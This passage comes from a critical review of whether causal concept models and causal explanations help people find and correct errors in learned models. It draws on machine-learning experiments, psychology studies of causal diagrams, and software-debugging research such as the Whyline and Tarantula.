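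An accurate graph of the world could make diagnosis easier, because a doctor could check the arrows against what she knows about disease. The equations are harder to check. Each variable is a weighted sum of its parents, but a separate network computes new weights for every input. A user can read the equation for one patient and find a weight that looks wrong, but can't fix the rule for every patient by changing a single number.

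De Felice and colleagues also tested corrections with true labels, starting at the top of the graph and working down. Their model gained more accuracy on downstream variables than the alternatives did, and from fewer corrections. In a more revealing experiment with a planted fault, the models had to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. Every odd digit was green in the training images, but every even digit was green in the test images. All the models, including theirs, failed at first because their encoders had learned to use colour as a shortcut. But the language model had deleted the arrow from colour to the answer, so once the software corrected the digit's value, accuracy rose to about 90%, the largest improvement of any model. The encoder is still faulty, as with the scanner's tag in the lung-disease model, so the next image will need the same correction.

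Another experiment shows a possible drawback of blocking. De Felice and colleagues imagined a hiring manager who prefers attractive actors. They added an attribute called "qualified", which reflects the manager's biased criteria, and made the hiring decision depend on it and on whether the actor has the pointy nose that the role requires. Fixing "qualified" reduced the effect of attractiveness on hiring to 0. In one ordinary bottleneck model, the same step raised the effect from 12.3 to 21.9 points. If a user fixes "qualified" at the same value for everyone, the decision depends only on nose shape. If she instead enters each applicant's true value, attractive applicants still do better, because the attribute favours them by definition. The measured effect is 0 in both cases, so she can't use it to determine whether she has made the decision fair.

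### A graph of a copy

*DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) leaves the original black-box model unchanged and trains a second model, the *surrogate*, to imitate its scores. The surrogate contains the concepts and the causal graph. Users must supply the concepts, but they can either draw the graph themselves or have an algorithm derive it from data. To explain a score, the surrogate sets a concept to 1 or 0 and calculates how much its own score changes. An analyst reviewing a suspicious online purchase could use this to see how much each concept contributed.

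Moreira and colleagues tested the method on bird photographs and on retail transactions, some of them fraudulent, and report that it imitated the black boxes more closely than other concept-based explanation methods. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because one version includes the black box's own score among the inputs that determine the arrow weights, to improve the match. A surrogate given the score can reproduce it even if the concepts explain little of it.

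Dominici and colleagues object that even if the surrogate's outputs closely match the black box's, it may not be faithful, because it may reach the same score by different steps. Correcting a concept in the surrogate also doesn't fix the black box, which continues to make the same mistake.

### When information bypasses the concepts

A causal model that computes its own answers avoids a mismatched copy, but its graph can still leave out much of what determines the answer. One reason is *concept leakage*, which occurs when a concept variable carries information other than the concept it is named for. This happens easily in models that represent concepts as embeddings. The vector for "smoker" comes from the whole image, so it could also encode the scanner's tag, and the next network could use the tag even though the graph has no arrow for it.

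Dominici and colleagues ran a test that bears on this, though they designed it to measure something else. They removed relevant concepts from a synthetic dataset and retrained the models. The ordinary bottleneck model became less accurate with fewer concepts, while the causal model scored about 85% with either all the concepts or only a tenth of them. They present this as a strength, which it is for accuracy. But a model that does equally well without nine-tenths of the relevant concepts must be getting the information some other way, which is a warning for anyone tracing an error.

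De Felice and colleagues found something similar when they randomly reversed, added and removed arrows in the graph itself. On a simulated dataset about lung disease, accuracy was 71.8% when they altered 5% of the arrows and 70.2% when they altered all of them. On an insurance dataset, it was 67.2% in both cases. They conclude that the model is robust to a wrong graph, but this also means that good test accuracy is no evidence that the displayed arrows are right.

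The printed rules have gaps of the same kind. In dSprites, Dominici and colleagues made a shape large only if it was a heart on the right. Their model learned the rule that a shape is a heart if it is large. Taken literally, this rule would classify every small heart on the left as a square, yet the model is 99.4% accurate across all variables. Unless such hearts were very rare in the data, the model must be classifying them using the image vectors, which the printed rule omits.

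Dominici and colleagues ask a what-if question about CelebA that shows how this could mislead a user. The model describes the person in a photograph as smiling, not attractive and not wearing lipstick. When they set "wearing lipstick" to yes, the model also changes "attractive" and "heavy makeup" to yes. This fits a version of the model whose graph came from a causal discovery algorithm, in which an arrow runs from lipstick to attractiveness. In the graph that the model learned itself, the arrow runs the other way, so the same change should not affect attractiveness. The two versions have almost the same accuracy, at 78.4% and 78.2%, but a user would draw opposite conclusions from them about whether lipstick affects attractiveness.

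Even with the supplied graph, the printed rules don't fully predict the model's behaviour. Under one rule, makeup is sufficient for wavy hair, but when Dominici and colleagues add makeup in the same example, the hair remains "not wavy". A user who had studied the rules would have answered this what-if question wrongly, and Dominici and colleagues define causal transparency as the ability to answer such questions.

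Leakage can also weaken corrections. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the ordinary bottleneck model outperformed the causal one after the software had corrected every concept. Dominici and colleagues attribute this partly to how they disturbed the inputs. A correction in their model selects the vector for the true value, but the encoder has computed that vector from the disturbed image, so it may be unlike any vector produced in training. In an ordinary bottleneck model, a correction is just a number, so the disturbance can't affect it. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues studied corrections on inputs that differ from the training data and found a weakness in current concept-based models, which they named *leakage poisoning*. Corrections may therefore be least dependable on unfamiliar inputs, where a user would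 expect the most mistakes.

### What the labels supply and a user may lack

Oracle corrections show that these models can make good use of a correct value, since correcting one value also updates whatever depends on it. This saves the user effort, but only after they have noticed the error and located it.

In the rival models, the software corrected the worst-predicted concepts first, which requires the true labels. A practical advantage of having a causal graph is that a real user could instead start with the concepts that have the most descendants, since this requires only the graph. But those are the concepts where a mistake would spread furthest, and the model's actual mistake may be elsewhere. In the small lung-disease model, smoking and cough each have two descendants and age has one, so a doctor following this order would check smoking and cough before age, even if the model had misread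 only age.

The user must also know the true value. Suppose a detector is right about smoking for 90% of patients, and a doctor relying on what patients tell her is right for 85%. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree in 22% of cases. Only the doctor is right in 8.5% of cases, and only the detector is right in 13.5%, so when she overrules the detector she is right only 39% of the time (8.5 out of 22). In a causal model, each of her mistakes would also spread to the estimates of inflammation and risk. The causal links therefore increase the harm of wrong corrections as well as the benefit of right ones. A test with perfect labels can measure only the benefit, because it includes no wrong corrections.

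A true correction can also do harm if the equations downstream are wrong. In dSprites, the answer is positive for shapes that are both large and red. Under the learned rules, a large shape is a heart, a heart is red, and the answer depends on size and colour. Suppose the model misreads a large blue heart as small. The rules then give a blue square and the answer "negative", which happens to be correct. If a user corrects the size, the shape correctly changes to a heart, but the colour also changes to red and the answer to "positive", which is wrong. The image vectors might prevent this in practice, but the printed rules contain no warning of it.

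For some concepts, it is doubtful whether there is a true value to enter. The CelebA label for "attractive" records an opinion. On CIFAR-10, software chose and labelled the concepts, so the labels that replaced the model's guesses were partly the output of other models. Such labels provide a consistent way to score an experiment, but a person looking at the same photograph could reasonably enter a different value.

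None of these difficulties arose in the experiments, because nobody had to make the choices. Dominici and colleagues say their results enable "human-in-the-loop corrections", but the paper and its appendices report no human participants. De Felice and colleagues state in their conference checklist that their work involved no research with human subjects. The gains from seven corrections on CelebA therefore apply to a user who picks the concepts in a prescribed order, knows every value and never changes a correct value to an incorrect one.

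## Evidence from outside machine learning: causal diagrams and software debugging

Psychologists and software engineers have studied people who receive causal information and then have to act on it. These studies concerned bodyweight, retirement savings or ordinary computer programs, so they apply to errors in learned models only by analogy. But the participants had to work out what the information implied, which nobody has to do in an oracle correction.

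### Everyday decisions with a causal diagram

In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) tested whether the kind of diagram that causal-discovery software produces helps people make everyday choices. They recruited American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In their first experiment, 1,718 participants advised Jane, a new student who wants to avoid gaining weight. She could take a 30-minute walk every weekend, maintain a healthy diet, avoid her friends or watch less television. The researchers counted the diet as correct because it was the most direct cause of weight change. A third of the participants saw only the question, a third also read a short text about what affects weight, and a third saw the question with the same information in a diagram.

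The extra information made the answers worse. Without it, 88.8% of participants chose the diet, compared with 82.7% of those who read the text and 80.1% of those who saw the diagram. With the diagram, the share who recommended the weekend walk rose from 9.1% to 14.5%, and the share who told Jane to avoid her friends rose from 0.9% to 4.4%. The diagram included exercise as a cause and friends as an indirect one, so some people may have given too much weight to a weak cause it showed. Participants who called the diagram helpful were no more accurate than those who didn't.

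The next experiment produced the opposite result. Its 582 participants advised Bob, who has type 2 diabetes and wants to avoid insulin injections, about an evening at a fast food restaurant. The best option combined a chicken salad with a bike ride. Among people without diabetes, a simple diagram raised accuracy from 69.9% to 86.6%. Among the 23 people with diabetes, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 50.0%, though in such a small group this difference could easily be due to chance. Zheng and colleagues then repeated both questions with new participants, and later added questions about retirement savings and preventing diabetes.

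| Question | Correct without causal information | Correct with a causal diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 88.8% | 80.1% |
| Weight, repeated | 89.1% | 77.4% |
| Managing diabetes, people without it | 69.9% | 86.6% |
| Managing diabetes, people without it, repeated | 66.9% | 86.6% |
| Retirement savings | 70.3% | 58.0% (text or diagram) |
| Preventing diabetes, people without it | 68.9% | 74.7% (not significant) |

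Confidence moved in the same direction as accuracy. With the diagram, the share of people who were very confident in their answer fell from 82.6% to 69.5% on the weight question and rose from 41.7% to 68.8% on the question about Bob. Zheng and colleagues conclude that people struggle to combine a diagram with beliefs they already hold, and that newcomers to a subject benefit because they have fewer such beliefs.

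The evidence for harm on particular questions is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. The weight and diabetes questions differ in more than familiarity. Bob's best option combined two causes from the diagram, while Jane's adviser had to pick the strongest of several. Comparing people with and without diabetes on the same question avoids this problem, but few participants had the disease. The last experiment included 19 who did, and their accuracy was 100% without causal information and 41.7% with it. On the retirement question, causal information lowered accuracy whether or not people had made investment choices for their own retirement, which is hard to explain by personal experience alone.

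If the explanation is right, people with existing beliefs about a subject, such as lung specialists, might get less from a model's causal graph than newcomers would. This is a difficulty because they are also the people who know enough about the task to tell whether the model is wrong. However, Zheng and colleagues gave people accurate diagrams to use, and no participant had to judge whether a diagram was right. A specialist debugging a model has a different task, because the graph may describe a mistaken inference, and a conflict between the graph and her beliefs could help her find the mistake.

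### Larger diagrams and overrated understanding

Zheng and colleagues also asked participants about invented systems, about which nobody could have prior beliefs. When the problem was to make a conveyor belt run as fast as possible using three switches, 92.0% of participants succeeded with a diagram and 89.2% with a text. On a slightly more complex problem, involving two robots that respond to coloured lights, accuracy fell to 81.1% with the diagram and 69.4% with the text. The diagram therefore had a clear advantage when there were more relationships to track.

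The text did better than the diagram for a simple causal chain. In this problem, aliens can plant thoughts in each other's minds, and each transmission succeeds 90% of the time. Vop influences Ker, and Ker influences Ogg. The best way to make Ogg think of ice cream is to put the thought in Ker's mind, because a thought that starts with Vop needs two transmissions and reaches Ogg only 81% of the time. With the text, 78.6% of participants chose Ker, compared with 70.2% with the diagram. Most of the others chose Vop. People tracing an error through a model have to follow similar chains, and they can't assume that a diagram will make the right place to intervene obvious.

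Later experiments tested how much of a diagram to show. *Causal information changes how we reason* (Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues, 2025) describes work on choices such as buying a house, in which narrowly targeted causal information improved people's decisions and extra information made them worse. Highlighting the relevant paths in a complex diagram had much the same effect as showing only those paths. A designer might therefore be able to show a large graph and highlight the relevant part, but when the task is to find an unknown error, the designer doesn't know in advance which part that is.

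People also tend to think they understand mechanisms better than they do, which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called the *illusion of explanatory depth*. In 2002, they asked people to rate their understanding of how various things work, write a detailed explanation, and then rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. Mills and Keil (2004) point out in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* that adults judge their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures much more accurately.

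Rozenblit and Keil's finding is a reason to distrust studies that ask users how well they understand a model before the users have tried to explain or predict anything. It doesn't show that causal diagrams create false confidence, because they measured what people thought they knew without a diagram. In the repeated diabetes question, confidence was a reasonable guide to accuracy. Among people who had seen the diagram, 93.5% of those who were very confident were right, compared with 71.4% of those who were somewhat confident. They rated their confidence after answering the question, so they had already had to use what they knew.

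### Asking why a program did something

Software debugging is a closer comparison, because the programmer starts with a wrong output and looks for the step that produced it. In *Designing the Whyline* (2004), Ko and Myers presented a tool that lets programmers start with a question about the output. They built it for Alice, a system for creating animated 3D worlds by dragging pieces of code into place. In earlier studies, they had found that half of all errors in Alice programs came from false assumptions programmers made while trying to fix other errors.

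One of their participants, whom they call Ellen, was building a version of the video game Pac-Man. Her character, Pac, was supposed to shrink when a ghost touched him, but he stayed the same size. With the Whyline, she dealt with the problem in four steps:

1. While the game ran, the software recorded every value that the program assigned or used.
2. Ellen opened a menu of "why did" and "why didn't" questions, which the software had built from the objects in her program, and chose the question about why Pac had not resized.
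3. The software found the code that would have resized Pac, identified the condition that had prevented it from running, and traced how that condition had got its value.
4. It displayed these events on a timeline, with arrows for cause and effect. Ellen could drag a marker back through time or click on an event to see its causes.

The timeline showed that a variable called "isEaten" was true for the big dot. Ellen realised that Pac had eaten the dot, which stops the ghost from chasing him, so he was not supposed to shrink. Her program was behaving correctly and her expectation was wrong. Without the timeline, she might have looked for a fault that did not exist.

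To answer a "why did" question, the software traces backwards from the event through the values and conditions that produced it. The answer is a small causal graph of one run of the program. The graph leaves out everything that had no influence on the event, and shows only the most recent causes until the programmer asks for more.

To test the Whyline, Ko and Myers gave master's students 90 minutes to build a Pac-Man game with six specified behaviours. The five students with the tool completed an average of 3.20 behaviours, and the four without it completed 2.25. Six debugging problems came up in both groups, so Ko and Myers could compare how long each group took to diagnose the error after seeing the failure.

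| Programming error | Seconds without the Whyline | Seconds with it |
|---|---|---|
| Resized Pac to 0, which Alice ignores | 330 | 38 |
| Left out the event that moves the ghost | 75 | 8 |
| Referred to the wrong dot | 91 | 9 |
| Linked an arrow key to the wrong direction | 182 | 28 |
| Set the collision distance too small | 207 | 27 |
| Left out the event that makes Pac eat the big dot | 49 | 10 |

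The totals are 934 seconds without the Whyline and 120 seconds with it, a reduction by a factor of 7.8. Few studies measure diagnosis this directly, but the exact factor means little with nine participants. Ko and Myers did not assign participants to groups at random, since the students without the Whyline had taken part in an earlier study. They also improved the tool between sessions. The first student to use it did not find it useful for any of his three questions, while the last found it useful for all five of his.

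A later version works on programs in Java, a language that professional developers use. *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline* describes a painting program that draws lines in the wrong colour. The programmer clicks on a line and asks why it has that colour. The tool takes her to the code that set the colour, where she can see that the program reads the green slider instead of the blue one. In an earlier study without the Whyline, people took a median of 10 minutes to find this fault, mostly by searching the code for the word "color".

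In *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline*, Ko and Myers report an experiment with two real bug reports from an open-source project. Some participants used the Whyline, and others used a breakpoint debugger, which pauses a program at a line the programmer chooses. The Whyline users succeeded about three times as often and worked about twice as fast. The experiment had only 20 participants, but it is better evidence than the Pac-Man study because they were looking for real faults in a program of about 150,000 lines, rather than in one they had just written.

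Other ways of displaying a program's execution can also help. In *A Controlled Experiment for Program Comprehension*, Cornelissen, Zaidman and van Deursen (2010) found that adding a visual trace to a standard programming environment reduced the time people needed to complete tasks by 22% and increased the correctness of their answers by 43%. The tasks tested whether people understood a program, so the results are relevant to locating a fault but not to recognising one.

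### Narrowing the search without explaining the fault

Software engineers separately tested whether a causal graph helps by limiting the search to a wrong value's ancestors, as the Whyline's success might seem to confirm. They called this approach *program slicing*. A slice is the set of statements in a program that could affect a chosen variable at a chosen point. If the variable has a wrong value there, the fault must be in the slice, and the programmer can ignore the rest of the code.

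The experiments on slicing were small and had mixed results. *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (Parnin and Orso, 2011) reviews several of them. Weiser and Lyle found no benefit when programmers debugged a 100-line program with a slicing tool. They found a benefit for some faults when they used a 25-line program and gave people a printout of a narrower slice. Kusumoto and others compared three students who had a slicing tool with three who didn't, and found no significant difference on programs of about 400 lines. On programs of 25 to 52 lines, the tool saved time on some faults. Samples this small could have missed a real benefit, but Parnin and Orso identify a more basic problem, which is that the slice is too large to be useful in most realistic programs.

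Parnin and Orso then tested Tarantula, a different way to narrow the search. It compares the lines of code that run in failed tests with those that run in successful tests, and ranks each line by how suspicious it is. Parnin and Orso gave 24 graduate students two faults to find and fix, with up to 30 minutes for each. One was in a Tetris game of about 2,400 lines, where a square block rose when the player tried to rotate it. The other was in NanoXML, a program of about 4,400 lines that reads structured text files. Each student had the ranked list for one fault and only ordinary debugging tools for the other.

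The list saved little time. Students took an average of 12 minutes 42 seconds on Tetris with the list and 14 minutes 14 seconds without it. On NanoXML, the averages were 20 minutes 16 seconds and 22 minutes 30 seconds. Neither difference was statistically significant. Among the ten students who solved both problems, those with the list were significantly faster on Tetris, taking 8 minutes 51 seconds rather than 14 minutes 28 seconds. Parnin and Orso interpret this as a benefit for experts. But they selected these ten students by their results, and the ones who worked without the list were no faster than the average for all students without it, so the ten may not have been especially skilled.

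A better ranking didn't help either. In a test with ten more students, Parnin and Orso moved the NanoXML fault from 83rd to 16th place on the list for half of them. Those five students took slightly longer than the other five, though groups this small can reveal only a large effect.

Records of what students clicked on show that ten opened the faulty line from the list, but only one of them stopped using the tool at that point. The other nine continued for another ten minutes on average, so they had reached the fault without recognising it. Many participants wanted to see the values of variables and some explanation of why each line was on the list. A causal trace provides the values and part of the explanation, which may be why the Whyline did better. However, these studies did not compare the two tools directly, and they used different programs and faults.

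The fault in Tetris was a wrong setting for the number of ways a square can be turned. Parnin and Orso also noticed that several students without the list left this setting alone and rewrote the rotation code to avoid the symptom, while nobody with the list did this. A doctor using the lung-disease model would make a similar repair if she recorded a smoker as a non-smoker to get the right output. Fixing a visible failure is therefore weak evidence that someone has found its cause.

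*Causal Testing* (Johnson, Brun and Meliou, 2018) took a more explicitly causal approach, based on counterfactuals. Starting from a run that fails, the software looks for runs that are as similar as possible but don't fail. Johnson and colleagues explain that if making a successful run any more similar to the failed one brings the failure back, the remaining difference should reveal the cause. The method intervenes on the program's input, and the programmer learns by comparing the runs, without tracing every step in between.

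In an experiment, 37 developers identified the cause of a defect 80% of the time with standard testing tools and 86% of the time with Causal Testing. This gain was much smaller than the Whyline's, perhaps partly because the developers already did well with the standard tools. Johnson and colleagues also found that the method could be applied to 71% of the real defects in Defects4J, a standard collection.

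### Would the same tools work on a learned model?

The strongest reason to expect a similar benefit is that a learned model is also a program, and software can record every step of its computation. In the small lung-disease model, a user could ask a tool like the Whyline "Why is R = 1?" for a 50-year-old smoker without a cough, and it could show that S = 1 made I = 1, which made R = 1. It could leave out cough and age, since both are 0 for this patient. If the user asked "Why isn't R = 1?" for a 70-year-old non-smoker without a cough, it could show that age contributes 0.4 to a sum that has to reach 0.6. The Whyline's results support such selective answers about one case more than displaying the whole graph. The experiments on everyday decisions also give some support to selective answers, because people did better with targeted information than with extra detail.

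However, programmers usually know what their program should do. The experimenters had given Ellen the rules of Pac-Man. The students who debugged Tetris received a description of the failure, and Tarantula and Causal Testing need runs that someone has already classified as right or wrong. These studies therefore measured how well people locate and explain a failure once they know about it. A doctor using a model to diagnose a patient may not know when the model has failed.

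Program variables also have more dependable meanings than learned concepts. The variable "isEaten" becomes true only when a line of code sets it, and a programmer can read that line. A trace through the lung-disease model would end at S = 1, even if the scanner's tag had caused that value. If users extended the trace into the image encoder, they would find thousands of numerical weights and no line of code to read.

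Even when a trace leads to the right place, a fault may be harder to recognise in a learned model than in ordinary code. The names in a program show what its code is for, so a programmer can see that code for the blue part of a colour should not read the green slider. A threshold learned in training, like the 0.5 in the lung-disease model, has no such indication of its purpose.

A learned model can also give a wrong answer when nothing in it needs repair. If 90% of patients with the same symptoms have a disease, a model given only the symptoms should predict the disease for all of them, and it will be wrong about 10%. A user who asked a "why" question about one of those mistakes would still be led to an equation, and changing it could make the model worse for the other 90%.

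## Experiments on whether causal explanations help people predict a model

Researchers have also tested causal explanations directly on learned models, mostly agents that play games or drive simulated cars. An *agent* here is a program that chooses one action after another. Many agents learn by *reinforcement learning*, trying actions and favouring those that earn rewards, so nobody writes their strategy by hand. The most informative of these experiments asked people to predict what the agent would do next, a task called *forward prediction*.

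### Predicting an agent in StarCraft II

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to play a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases, train troops and try to destroy each other's forces. The agent could only build a supply depot, build a barracks, train troops or attack.

The causal graph has nine variables, including the numbers of barracks, troops and destroyed enemy buildings. Each arrow is labeled with an action. For example, arrows labeled "train troops" run from supply depots and barracks to the number of troops, because depots and barracks affect that number only when the agent trains troops. The researchers drew the arrows by hand, and software learned the structural equations from games the agent played during training.

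To explain an action, the software follows the arrows from that action to the goal of destroying enemy units and buildings. It then keeps only the beginning and end of the chain to make the explanation short. For a "why not" question, it compares the chain for the agent's action with the chain for the alternative. In one example, a user asks why the agent built a supply depot and not a barracks. The agent had one depot, and according to the equations, a barracks would have been the better choice if it had three. The software answers that a depot is more desirable because the agent needs more depots to destroy more units and buildings. A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), adds *opportunity chains*, in which one event makes a later one possible.

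Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk and split them into four equal groups. The first group received the causal explanations just described, which the researchers call abstract. The second received a detailed version, whose graph also included the agent's smallest individual actions. The third group learned only which variable an action was likely to increase, and the fourth watched the game without explanations.

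After training, participants watched five 15-second clips. Those in the explanation groups could ask "why" or "why not" about any of the four actions, and received a sentence and the relevant part of a graph. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. In four clips the agent's behaviour followed a causal chain that participants had already seen, and in the rest it was new but they could work it out by combining chains. A correct prediction scored two points, "I don't know" scored one, and a wrong prediction scored zero.

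| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 | Correct predictions out of 8 | Compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, abstract | 10.90 | 5.5 | p = 0.006 |
| Causal, detailed | 10.20 | 5.1 | p = 0.097 |
| Relevant variable only | 8.97 | 4.5 | p = 0.930 |
| None | 8.53 | 4.2 | – |

The abstract explanations helped. If they made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance in only about 6 out of 1,000 experiments. The third column shows the size of the benefit more clearly. It comes from a second analysis, in which "I don't know" earned nothing. People with the abstract explanations made about 1.2 more correct predictions out of eight than people with no explanations. With only 30 people in each group, the true gain could be anywhere from a quarter of a prediction to two predictions.

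People shown the detailed explanations did not do significantly better than people shown no explanation. This is weak evidence that the extra detail did any harm, because the two causal groups differed by less than a point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.735).

The abstract explanations also beat the relevant-variable explanations (p = 0.034). Both groups saw a graph, so the benefit didn't come just from having one. It is harder to say which part of the causal explanation helped. The relevant-variable explanations already described an effect, since they told people that an action was likely to increase a variable. The causal explanations added the agent's goal and a comparison with the action it didn't take, and either might have helped people predict its next move without any graph.

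Participants' own ratings would not have revealed much of this. The abstract group rated its explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the relevant-variable group did, but the groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought they understood the agent or in how much they trusted it. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction before they trust an agent, or that this one may not have been a trustworthy player. If it played badly, an explanation that left trust unchanged was not necessarily a failure.

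### An explanation that assumes a competent agent

The StarCraft graph describes how actions affect the game. It contains nothing about the neural network that chose the actions, so it would be just as accurate for an agent that played badly. Using the graph to explain the agent's decisions requires assuming that the agent pursues the goal sensibly.

Madumal and colleagues use this assumption explicitly in a test without human participants. Their software compares the game's current state with the state the equations predict, finds the variable with the largest gap, and predicts that the agent will take the action that affects it. They reason that the agent will try to follow the best strategy. This method predicted the StarCraft agent's actions with up to 94.7% accuracy, but its accuracy was only about 57% for a simulated two-legged walker, whose continuous movements do not fit the method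 well.

Assuming that an agent is competent helps people predict a good player but makes a bad player's faults harder to find. Suppose a bug makes the agent keep building supply depots long after it has enough. A user who asks why it built one will learn that it did so to have more depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. She would get the same answer if building the depot had been an excellent choice, so she can't tell from it whether the agent had a good reason. A "why not" question might reveal the problem if she could see that the agent had 30 depots when, by the equations, it needed only three, but the researchers' example answer omits the numbers.

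### Changing inputs to reach a target

Hoque and Mueller (2021) tested a graph of the model that actually produced the predictions, so their experiment is closer to debugging in this respect. Their tool, *Outcome-Explorer*, displays a causal graph with a dial on each variable. When a user turns a dial, the software recalculates everything downstream, including the final prediction, such as the price of a house. If the user sets a variable that normally depends on others, the arrows into it fade.

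They asked 18 people without machine-learning expertise to use a simple version of this graph and SHAP, a popular method that scores how much each input contributed to a prediction. Both displays explained the same causal model. Each participant used both, once with data on house prices and once with data on diabetes, and the researchers varied the order. In a typical task, the participant started with a house priced at $35,000 and had to lower the predicted price to $25,000 while changing the inputs as little as possible.

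Hoque and Mueller measured understanding by counting how often participants changed a variable that could not affect the result at that moment. For example, in the small lung-disease model, changing smoking has no effect once someone has set inflammation by hand. Participants made an average of 5.68 such changes with SHAP and 3.00 with the graph, or 47% fewer (p < 0.02).

SHAP also gave these variables a score of zero, but participants went on changing them. Some thought that a variable might become important later, or that it might work indirectly through another one. These are sensible guesses for someone who sees only a list of scores, and the graph shows whether they are right. Someone looking for an error could also use the graph to rule out variables that have no route to the output.

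However, the graph did not significantly reduce the total number of changes participants made (10.21, against 12.74 with SHAP), and they took about as long with each. Subtracting the useless changes leaves 7.2 with the graph and 7.1 with SHAP, so the graph did not reduce changes to the variables that mattered. The benefit appeared larger in participants' ratings. On a seven-point scale, they rated the graph 6.11 and SHAP 4.34 for helping them understand the model, but they trusted the two about equally.

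The measure is also slightly biased towards the graph, because the fading arrows mark the variables that no longer respond to their causes. Participants could avoid useless changes by following this signal, even if they could not explain it. This would still help them in practice, but it would be weaker evidence that they understood the model.

The researchers supplied the target and the model contained no planted fault, so participants in this experiment never had to decide whether a prediction was right. Someone can even succeed at this kind of task by making the wrong repair, such as recording a smoker as a non-smoker to stop the lung-disease model from flagging him.

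### A graph learned from recorded games

Drawing a graph by hand is practical for nine variables in a familiar game, but harder for a system that nobody understands well. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) used software to learn the arrows from recordings of an agent playing MicroRTS, a small strategy game that researchers built for testing AI. They chose variables such as the number of workers or barracks on each side.

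For every pair of variables, the software estimates how a change in one affects the next change in the other while the remaining variables stay fixed. It draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of the estimates for that pair have the same sign. One graph summarises all the games, and a local graph shows the arrows and their strengths at a single moment.

Zhang and colleagues say that their causal graph is a surrogate for the agent's behaviour and does not describe its internal computation. The graph's arrows also represent different kinds of fact. An arrow from barracks to light troops mostly reflects the rules of MicroRTS, where barracks produce light troops. An arrow showing that more heavy troops lead to fewer ranged troops reflects how the agent divides its resources. Only the second kind of arrow could point to a flaw in the agent's strategy, but both kinds look the same on the screen.

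To test the local graphs, Zhang and colleagues recruited eight strategy game players who had played for an average of more than 1,000 hours. Each answered different multiple-choice questions with and without a local graph. Without the graph, they could see SHAP scores and look back at earlier moments in the game, but they could not look back when they had the graph. They got eight of eight answers right with the graph and four of eight without it.

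This result is encouraging, but the test was very small. The totals imply one answer per player in each condition, so four players were right only with the graph and the other four were right both times. If the graph made no difference, all four changes would go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and say they did not design it for statistical comparisons.

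The questions may also have been easy to answer by reading the graph. One asked which of the agent's units would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy troops. A player with the local graph could look for arrows leading out of the enemy's heavy troops, while a player without it had to reason from the state of the game. The other published example asked players to choose the agent's plan against the same threat from eight options. The result is therefore weaker evidence about whether players had formed an understanding they could apply without the graph, although reading answers off a graph is a legitimate use of it, and people debugging a model would do the same.

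Even these experts sometimes needed help. In one local graph, a pair of arrows showed heavy and ranged troops each reducing the other, which one player initially found hard to understand. After the experimenter explained it, the player recognised a trade-off between two uses of the same resources. The same pair of arrows disappeared from an example of the graph for all games when Zhang and colleagues required stronger evidence for each arrow. A user working alone might therefore struggle to interpret a relationship that the data only weakly support.

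The *CausalXRL* study gives no direct evidence that its method helps people debug AI systems, although the conference's plain-language summary suggests that it can. The players explained and predicted the agent's behaviour but did not look for faults in it. Zhang and colleagues hope to let experts edit the graph and simulate how the agent's strategy would change, which would make it possible to test whether the method helps people fix faults.

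### Explanations that people prefer

Other studies asked people which explanations they liked. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, built a causal model of the computation that determines a simulated car's actions. Such a model is closer to what someone debugging a system needs than a graph of the game or a surrogate. The researchers showed 189 people short driving scenes and asked them to rank explanations from seven methods, all in the form "The car did this because of that".

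Four of the methods were causal and explained the car's action by the current situation, its rewards, the likely effects of its actions, or the future states it could reach. The other three were older methods that covered the first three subjects without a formal analysis of causes. For each of those three subjects, people preferred the causal version. But they ranked the older method that described the current situation above the causal explanations about rewards and likely effects. The subject of an explanation therefore mattered to people at least as much as how the software had selected it.

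*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CEMA, a system that uses causal reasoning without a fixed graph to explain a self-driving car's actions. CEMA rewinds a traffic simulation to a point before the action, runs it forward 100 times with variations, and finds which events tend to accompany the action. If the car usually changes lanes when the vehicle ahead slows down and rarely does so otherwise, CEMA gives the slowing vehicle as a cause. It can also report the action's purpose, such as reaching the destination sooner.

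Gyevnar and colleagues first asked 54 people to explain the car's behaviour in their own words. Another 200 people then rated a mixture of CEMA's explanations and the best human ones, and on average they rated CEMA's at least as highly. Participants who completed a trust questionnaire after seeing the explanations reported slightly more trust in self-driving cars than those who completed it before.

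Higher trust is desirable only if the car is trustworthy. In all four scenarios, CEMA explained manoeuvres that experts had already described as reasonable, so the study can't show whether a fluent explanation of a dangerous manoeuvre would also have raised people's trust in the car. A useful explanation should lower trust in that case.

There is also direct evidence that people's preferences can be a poor guide to how well they predict a model. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) asked 231 people to predict the behaviour of a simulated self-driving car on a highway before and after receiving an explanation. The car chose its actions using a *decision tree*, a series of questions about the traffic that ends in an action. Some participants saw the tree itself, while others saw the same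 rules as ordinary text or as a simple computer program.

Participants found text significantly more usable, but they predicted the car's actions better with the decision tree. Since every version described the same rules, the difference came from the format. Experience with computer science also affected how people perceived and used the explanations, as did having watched the car crash in an introductory video. A study can therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on whether it asks people which explanation they like or tests what they can do with it. The high ratings for causal explanations of driving leave open whether people could use them to predict the car. This result doesn't show that causal graphs work either, because a decision tree is not a causal graph.

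### From prediction to diagnosis

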